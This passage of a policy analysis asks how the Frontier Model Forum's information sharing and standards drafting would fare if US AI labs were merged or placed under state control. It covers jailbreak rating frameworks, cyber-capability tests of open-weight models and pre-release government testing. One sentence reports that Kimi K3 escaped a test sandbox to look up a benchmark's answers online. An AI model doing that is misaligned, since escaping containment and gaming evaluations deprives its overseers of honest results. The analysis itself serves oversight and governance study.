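If the program released its model, the Forum could therefore have nobody left to admit. The definition also accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a developer might still qualify if its model was unusually good at something dangerous. But the Forum sets its own rule, and its board could change it to admit new members. After a merger, a more sensible rule might be based on how much harm a model could do, since that doesn't decrease when the government releases a better model.

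### What these developers would need

Reports of jailbreaks are most useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it can add a safeguard the same day. Moonshot runs its model this way for its apps and its paid service for programmers. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer has much less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further. An open-weight developer therefore needs warnings before release, and it needs to know both whether the safeguards work and what the model can do without them.

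That makes tests for biological and cyber risk more important than jailbreak reports. Outside developers could use the test datasets that the Forum's members have built. But governments already do some testing of this kind. In July 2026 the British and American institutes evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, apparently before Moonshot had published K3's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as the model's launch date and July 27 as the deadline for publishing the weights.

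The institutes found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A forum could add little to an official test of such a prominent model. It could do more for developers whose models get less attention, and for anyone who wants to run such tests months before launch, while the training can still be changed.

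The largest gap is in how models are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of risk. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the company asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. To answer the first question, it tests the model and studies whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. To prepare for release, it opens models in stages, supports defenders and works with safety researchers, choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each step.

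In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It noted that Chinese open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it may not see a model before release. If later testing finds a problem in a hosted model, the developer can still fix it, but with an open-weight model, people mostly just learn what they are already exposed to.

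The committee wants new British laws and is collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20. A convention would take time, and British law can't govern how a company in Beijing trains a model. An industry body can have members in several countries without a treaty, so it could spread common practices sooner, but only among companies that chose to join.

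### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has already tried one such practice and published the result. Late in training, it noticed that Kimi was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

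Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, testing them on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

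Removing the obviously dangerous training material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But that loss was only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added over Kimi K3's score. Most of the hacking ability seems to come with skill at programming, so the model is still very good at hacking after the cuts. Someone who downloaded the weights could presumably also train the model on hacking material again.

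This is useful to any developer planning an open release, and it came from a company outside the Forum. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. A forum could organize that by agreeing on one test, so that a 9.5-point reduction meant the same thing at every company. It could also collect results for biology, where removing the data might work better or worse.

Moonshot's reason for stopping where it did would be harder to apply after a merger. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule works only while there are more capable public models to compare against. If the American labs merged and stopped releasing models, open-weight developers would probably catch up with the last public ones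 within months. After that, any open model that was better at hacking would extend the public frontier. Moonshot would have to stop improving its open models' hacking ability, drop the rule, or compare them with a secret American model whose abilities it could only guess. A forum could help with that comparison only if the program gave it at least a rough score for the secret model to pass on.

### The pilot with non-members

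The Frontier Model Forum plans a pilot to share information with frontier developers outside its membership, which could be a first step toward serving the companies that a merger left out. Its progress update doesn't name any companies or give a date for the pilot. The Forum also intends to give a wider circle access to tools that are too dangerous to publish, and to make its arrangements compatible with other channels, such as those for reporting incidents.

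The plan would let companies receive information without becoming members. A full member has to help fund the Forum for at least three years, but a company in the pilot might only have to sign an agreement on confidentiality and how the information is used. If the pilot ran for a year or two before a merger, the outside developers would already know the Forum's staff and have a secure way to exchange warnings. They might also have copies of the jailbreak collections and test datasets that members built.

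The pilot as planned would mostly share what six rich companies know with others that know less. After a merger, the six would stop contributing, and the collections would slowly go out of date unless the remaining companies added their own findings. Those companies would have findings to add. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, and other developers of long-running agents would want to hear about an incident like that in detail.

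### Who would pay, and who would have anything to share

If four small developers split the Forum's 2025 income of $3 million equally, each would owe $750,000 a year, or $2.25 million over a three-year commitment. A company that trains trillion-parameter models could afford this, but a university spin-off that adapts other people's models probably couldn't. The spin-off would also have to spare staff for workshops and tests.

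Richer companies have an interest in open models too. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, IBM, Cisco and Dell, signed a statement asking American policymakers to support open weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Three of the Forum's members, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed it. The signatories sell the chips, servers and cloud services that open models run on, and much of that business would survive a merger.

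Cloud companies could also contribute knowledge about misuse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who use the model will rent it from a cloud company, which can see attempts at misuse that Moonshot can't. The Forum also admits firms that only deploy frontier models at scale, so what remained of Amazon, Google and Microsoft after a merger might still qualify if they hosted outside models that met the Forum's definition of "frontier".

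But a body funded by this money would have trouble telling a member not to release a model. The July statement conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it also urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, and its signatories earn more when more people run open models. The Forum would also have competition for the role. Technology companies formed a separate Open Secure AI Alliance in July to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

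Money might be easier to replace than early warnings. The first developer to reach a level of capability learns what goes wrong there before the others arrive. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 had been at that level for 64 days. If Anthropic had found a new danger on the first day and passed it on, Moonshot would have had about two months to check its own model before publishing weights it could not recall. A national program would probably be further ahead, so its warnings could come earlier and be more useful, but it would also be much more likely to classify them.

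The program could warn developers without revealing how it knew of a risk. For instance, it could say that they should test for a certain ability before releasing any model above a certain score. CAISI could send such warnings without a forum, and it and its British counterpart have already published joint findings on a Chinese model. A forum would be more useful afterward, when a developer needed to ask engineers elsewhere how to run the test or respond to a bad result.

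Politics would probably keep that help from the developers who needed it most. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and in July the White House accused one Chinese developer, Moonshot, of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. American officials would be very unlikely to allow detailed warnings about hacking to reach a forum that included Moonshot. China might object too. In October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. Depending on the final wording, those rules could stop a Chinese developer from sharing its exploit tests with a foreign forum. A body limited to American and allied firms, such as Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, would be easier to run, but it would exclude the makers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek.

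Small developers might also find the large firms' rules too demanding. RAND, a policy research organization, warns in a report on securing AI developers that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. Even Moonshot's comparison required training a second version of the model without the cuts, which not every developer can afford. After a merger, the large firms would no longer write the rules, but their existing rules would remain, and those assume a laboratory with its own teams for biology, security and evaluation.

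A forum of smaller developers could instead ask for less from those whose models add less danger. If anyone can already download a model that is better at hacking, releasing a weaker one gives attackers little they don't already have. Its developer could run a short set of shared tests to confirm that it is weaker, while a developer about to release the strongest open model in the world would have to provide a full assessment. Moonshot already reasons roughly this way about its own releases. The arrangement would leave most of the work to the companies at the top of the open-weight rankings, which in late 2026 would mean relying on Chinese firms for the full assessments.

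## Whether the body could live on as a drafter of standards

A cloud company or an auditor can use a written standard without exchanging secrets with the people who drafted it. Drafting might therefore survive a merger more easily than information sharing. So far, though, nobody has to follow the Forum's briefs and reports. To continue drafting standards, the Forum would need people who still knew enough to write good ones and somebody who wanted to use the results.

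### How a practice becomes a standard

A safety practice usually begins as one company's method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that all six Forum members have published frameworks that name advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. Each company wrote its own framework, but where the methods overlap, the Forum can describe the common part in a brief. Other developers can then copy it, though they may interpret it differently.

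A formal standard comes from a standards organization, such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees circulate drafts, answer objections and vote on a final text. The text has to be clear enough for an outsider to check whether a company has followed it. AI developers' frameworks are still some way from this. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared them with international risk management standards and found both differences and common ground. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, saw much ambiguity about what to standardize for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

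A standard becomes binding when a law or a contract refers to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has written much of a private engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels into its own rules.

California has created a shorter route for turning the Forum's voluntary advice into a legal duty. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A Forum brief could plausibly count as industry consensus. The law doesn't require a company to adopt the brief, but it does require the company to comply with its own framework, so a Forum method becomes binding once the company writes it into that framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million,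 according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a method for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. These jailbreaks range from ones that produce answers of little practical use to ones that give an attacker dangerous abilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, organizations may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones.

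The method probably grew out of one company's work. In early July, Anthropic had published a draft scale that it was developing with outside partners, a date given by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Forum doesn't present its framework as a successor to that draft, but the four scoring categories match almost exactly:

| Forum category | Anthropic's equivalent | What Anthropic's draft measures |
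|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

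Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were four, a level 4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a level 1. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically level 0, because it gives an attacker nothing new.

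The rating therefore depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Forum calls its version preliminary. It plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Anyone can comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum will then consult its members and publish an update. The announcement includes endorsements from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no statement from Meta. The framework has gone from a company method to a shared one in about four months,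 but no standards organization or legislature appears to have adopted it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members are backing a body that may soon compete with it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates American brokers, who fund it. Most firms that trade for the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules.

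In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described an AI body that would choose the benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Labs would give it those models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before deployment in the United States. The body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some that the labs had never seen, so that they couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

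The Trump administration considered a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC would have supervised the new body. Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

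The federal plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

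OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some of them thought CAISI, which already tests models, lacked the resources for everything frontier models now require. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

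Much of the criticism concerns who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would make it harder for open-model developers to help set standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

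Other critics draw on finance. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would give self-regulators a narrow role under public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares labs that fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies not fund any of the work of defining "safe," though they could pay for shared testing tools.

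The three companies had apparently not launched the authority by early December 2026. If they launch it on schedule, it could take over much of the Forum's standards work even without a merger.

### What a self-regulator could do about a government program

A merger in the United States would probably absorb all three of the authority's founders, and FINRA's example offers little guidance on what would happen next. The Securities Exchange Act, under which FINRA works, exempts federal departments from any provision that doesn't specifically name them, so FINRA can't fine the Treasury even though it sells trillions of dollars of bonds.

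The authority would also lose its main threat. FINRA can expel a broker, which ends the broker's business with the public. Under Hassabis's plan, the body could eventually keep a model off the American market. Such a ban would not affect a national program that used its models internally or gave them only to other government agencies.

The authority could still certify auditors and set rules for private developers. But many of those developers would be makers of open models. Its founders had expected to leave them out at first, and they had the least say in its design. They might reasonably ask why they should obey a body created by companies that no longer existed. Congress could require the national program to obey the authority too, but that would turn a body founded by private companies into a public regulator.

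A drafter has an easier task than an enforcer because it doesn't need power over the program. It only needs the program, or somebody else, to find its standards useful.

### Why outside standards might still have users

For three decades, federal policy has favored private standards over ones the government writes for itself. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. That office's Circular A-119 lets officials join standards committees and vote as equals with the other members, and it lets agencies help pay for the work.

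A national program run by a federal agency would presumably come under the same policy. Even the military has found private standards useful. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the armed services to prefer commercial and performance standards to the Pentagon's own detailed specifications, partly because the specifications raised costs and deterred commercial suppliers.

However, the Forum isn't a voluntary consensus body as the circular defines one. Such a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, and have due process, a way to appeal and a procedure for reaching consensus. The Forum's member companies control its board, and they and the Forum will decide together which public comments on the jailbreak framework to accept. The Forum would have to change its rules or send its drafts to an organization that already qualifies.

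The second course seems more realistic, and the government has tried something like it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, has begun writing early drafts of AI standards and passing them to private standards organizations to finish. In September 2025, the Forum commented on the outline of one, about testing and evaluation. After a merger, the Forum's staff could write similar drafts for private developers.

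The main users of the body's standards might be suppliers, cloud companies and auditors outside the program. The program would buy chips, data center space and security software from private companies, and its contracts would need requirements that both sides could measure. A cloud company that hosted models from several outside developers would want a single jailbreak scale for all of them. Auditors also need criteria, and Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' practices meet relevant standards.

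Foreign buyers would have another reason to want an independent drafter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry judge international standards. They would probably be at least as wary of an American government program that graded its own models. A drafting body with foreign members and no tie to the program could be easier for them to accept, but it would be very different from the present Forum.

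### Why the program might write its own

The 1995 act gives agencies broad grounds to reject a private standard. Under the circular, a standard can be "impractical" if it would be inadequate, less useful than another standard or inconsistent with the agency's mission. A program that believed it was racing China could easily call a standard impractical if a committee had taken two years to write it. If the detailed reasons were classified, few people could challenge them.

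Internal rules would also be quicker to change, and secret tests would be harder to train for, as Hassabis recognizes in his plan. The test results could themselves be secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that tests of frontier AI will soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

When the program did want public standards, it could go through CAISI, which already tests models under agreements with the labs. Several proposals would strengthen CAISI or its parent agency, NIST. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal rules that included strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants NIST to become the country's hub for AI measurement and standards (*A New Endless Frontier*, 2026). After a merger, CAISI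 could ask the program for comments directly instead of relying on the Forum's.

CAISI looks like a more natural choice than an outside drafter for the program's own needs, but it could not replace one for every purpose. Foreign buyers might doubt its independence because it would belong to the same government as the program, and private developers would still want a say in rules that applied to them.

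### How far state laws could reach

State laws create much of the current demand for AI safety standards. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors need standards to audit against, so the Illinois law may create more demand for them than New York's.

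None of these laws could do much to a federal program. Under the US Constitution, states can't regulate the federal government directly without clear permission from Congress. Private contractors don't necessarily change that. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court affirmed that the same protection covers a federal facility run by a private company. Ohio's rule still applied to the plant because Congress had given permission.

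California's law would cover very little of a federal program even without this immunity. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a program that sold nothing might have no revenue. Many of the duties also depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Developers can redact published documents to protect national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits and keep the unredacted text for five years.

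One reporting duty might formally survive the merger. California requires developers of any size to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, if either causes death or injury, even when the incident falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If the law's word "person" covered a federal program, the program would seem to have to report such incidents, though the state would have trouble enforcing the requirement.

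Congress could let states regulate the national program. In 1992 it allowed them to fine federal facilities, including nuclear weapons sites, for violating hazardous waste rules. It could also bar states from regulating the program. OpenAI's June plan would copy parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. A revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, instead includes a federal floor, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. A floor would normally leave states free to demand more.

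California may soon adopt new rules for AI labs. In November 2026 a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed independent monitors inside the labs, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI self-improvement. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations in January. Such rules would need detailed technical standards, but applying the rules to a federal program would presumably face the same constitutional barrier as applying the existing laws.

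State demand would therefore shrink to the companies left out of a merger. Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceXAI would easily exceed the $500 million threshold if the government didn't absorb their AI divisions, but many smaller developers would fall below it. Federal documents might also meet some of the remaining demand. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal equivalent that the state has approved (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and CAISI could write the guidance for that as well.

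### Drafting without the most capable models

The jailbreak framework shows how much a drafter depends on current experience. Anthropic based its draft partly on its own work to prevent misuse, and the company asks outside security researchers to report the jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. After a merger, the Forum's staff would know what attackers could do with public tools, but not how much more they could do with a secret model.

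A scale written for weaker models could also stop distinguishing between jailbreaks of stronger ones. Anthropic's draft gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If a future model were far better than any human expert, nearly every successful jailbreak of it might earn the top score. The drafters would need to add higher levels and use examples from that model to decide where each should begin.

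Checking the scale would be harder too. The Forum wants to know whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and today it can ask teams from six companies that work on different models. Assessors inside one program would probably have similar training and might agree because they made the same mistakes. Outside assessors could give a second opinion only if the program showed them the jailbreak and what the model did.

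Some documents would go out of date faster than others. The Frontier Model Forum has published briefs on how to measure the computing power used in training and on what "red teaming" means, and its staff could keep these current without access to secret models. They would need that access to update thresholds for biological risk, which depend on what the newest models can do. The same is true of guidance on whether developers can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, the subject of a January 2026 brief. If the tests changed every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, a drafter that lost access for a year would miss four revisions.

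A drafter could get some of the missing experience from open-weight models. The best of them are close behind the public frontier, so the drafter could still write sound standards for the models that most people and companies used, though small developers might struggle to bear the cost. Those standards would be less reliable for the program's own models.

The program could help by sending engineers to the drafting committee, which Circular A-119 would allow. The engineers might not be free to describe what they had seen, but they could vote against a threshold they knew was too high. The other members would then have to decide how much weight to give an unexplained objection.

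## State control that stops short of a merger

A government can gain a lot of power over AI labs without merging them. It can test their models, keep the results secret, cancel contracts, take shares or direct the supply of chips. The Forum would keep its six members under all these measures, and they would still have useful information to share, though some kinds of control could stop them from sharing it.

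### Why control may come in steps

Under one theory, known as soft nationalization, the US government will gradually increase its control over the labs as its security worries grow, but will probably never merge them. (Thierer uses the phrase more narrowly.) Officials would choose from many measures, from monitoring and security rules to a say in a lab's daily management. They would take over completely only as a last resort.

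The theory rests partly on how hard a takeover would be. Google, Meta and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars, too much for the government to buy them whole. They have also built their products and long-term plans around their AI labs, and shareholders would fight the loss of those labs in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI. Most importantly, the government may not need to own a lab to get what it wants. If officials care mainly about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China, they can impose controls in those areas and leave the rest of the business alone.

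The best objection is that all this treats AI as a normal technology. Officials who believed a lab was about to build something that could overturn the balance of power or escape human control would not let share prices or lawsuits stop them. The government moved fast in September 2008, when it arranged an emergency loan to the insurer AIG within days and took almost 80 percent of the company in return.

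Defenders of the theory can reply that politicians rarely go from ordinary regulation to a takeover in a few months. Politicians would probably spend several years trying lesser measures first, and the success of those measures would help decide whether a merger followed. That seems right unless a crisis comes very suddenly, so the Forum would probably have to work under partial state control even if a merger came later. Events in 2026 fit the theory, but they would fit the first steps toward a merger about as well.

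### Testing agreements, secret thresholds and clearances

The mildest form of control is an agreement to let the government test a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. More large companies signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them of models that were still unreleased.

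Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support tests in classified settings, according to NIST (2026). An ordinary test doesn't harm the Forum, since the developer can still tell other members what it knows about its own model. But a classified test may produce results that the developer isn't free to share.

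Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, relies much more on secrecy. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs several agencies to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can then do three things:

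1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. It can help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. But participating developers may learn little about how the government judges their models. The order sets no deadlines for a response, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that companies have limited ability to challenge a decision based on a classified record.

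The White House also kept the details of the arrangement private. It reviewed a draft with several large companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). Secrecy law did not require this, because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes.

The Forum's work on agreed practice suffers first. Much of its most useful writing concerns thresholds, and the government now has a threshold for hacking that it shares with developers only "as appropriate". A member that knew this threshold might be unable to correct others in a meeting about where to set one. The Forum could still publish a brief, but readers could not tell whether it agreed with the government's rule.

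Security clearances would divide staff within companies as well as between them. The United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and the labs employ many foreign researchers. Even cleared staff need a work-related reason to see each secret. A company that wants to keep classified material needs its own clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The Forum would need a sponsor too. So would most of the universities and nonprofits with AI Safety Fund grants, if they wanted to check their tests against the government's benchmark.

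### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A defense contract gives officials more leverage over a company, because they can threaten to end the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

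Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by having the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department formally notified Anthropic on March 4, then canceled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

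The courts ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She thought the Pentagon could hardly have feared sabotage, since it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

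The appeals court's reasoning matters to the Forum, although neither ruling concerned it. Suppose the Forum's members had agreed that no model should control weapons until it passed a certain reliability test. If the September ruling stands, a company that followed this guidance and refused a military request could lose its defense business to a rival that ignored the guidance. Companies would then have good reason to keep military uses out of the Forum's guidance.

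Hegseth had also ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have worked under a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, and all three help fund and govern the Forum alongside Anthropic. Hegseth probably wasn't thinking of trade associations, and Lin blocked the order. But if the order had stood, a cautious lawyer might have advised those companies to stay away from joint meetings until the Pentagon explained what counted as business.

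Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the dispute, and four technology trade associations filed another. A safety forum whose members include both the blacklisted Anthropic and several of the Pentagon's suppliers would have found it harder to take a side.

### Government shareholdings

Small-scale public ownership has so far been mostly talk. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that giving Americans a stake in the leading AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax that the companies would pay in stock. Supporters of the idea within the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

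On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and Reuters relayed the story the same day in *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The conversations were very preliminary, and OpenAI hoped that other labs would hand over similar stakes. Officials had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were cool toward the idea. In August, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still described it as only a proposal and raised the suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic might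 be seeking insurance against regulation. The government appears not to have received any stake by early December.

Owning 5 percent of OpenAI would not let the government run the company, but it would give the government a financial interest in whether OpenAI released a model, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes. If the Forum advised its members to delay a type of model, the Treasury could lose money. The members could still exchange warnings, so this form of control would probably disrupt the Forum less than secrecy would.

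A government stake would not necessarily bring safety conditions either. According to Fortune (2026), when the government took shares in the chipmaker Intel, it dropped the profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant and its right to claw money back. The public might also struggle to see what the government owned, since private companies in which it holds shares make no public securities filings.

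### Computing power and the Defense Production Act

A government that controlled the supply of computing power could decide which labs can train large models. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law that Ackerman wanted to use for confiscation, comes closest to giving an American president this power. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and require a company to fill defense orders before any others. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

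No president appears to have used the Defense Production Act to ration computing power among AI labs. President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in October 2023 to make developers report on the training and testing of their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, and later blacklisted the company.

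Rationing chips would make the labs more guarded with one another. If officials decided every few months who should receive more, a lab that admitted to a serious failure might lose its share to a competitor. Outside researchers would also need an allocation, so the Forum's grants would buy less unless officials set some capacity aside. But officials could also make compliance with a Forum brief a condition of receiving chips, which would turn voluntary advice into something close to a rule.

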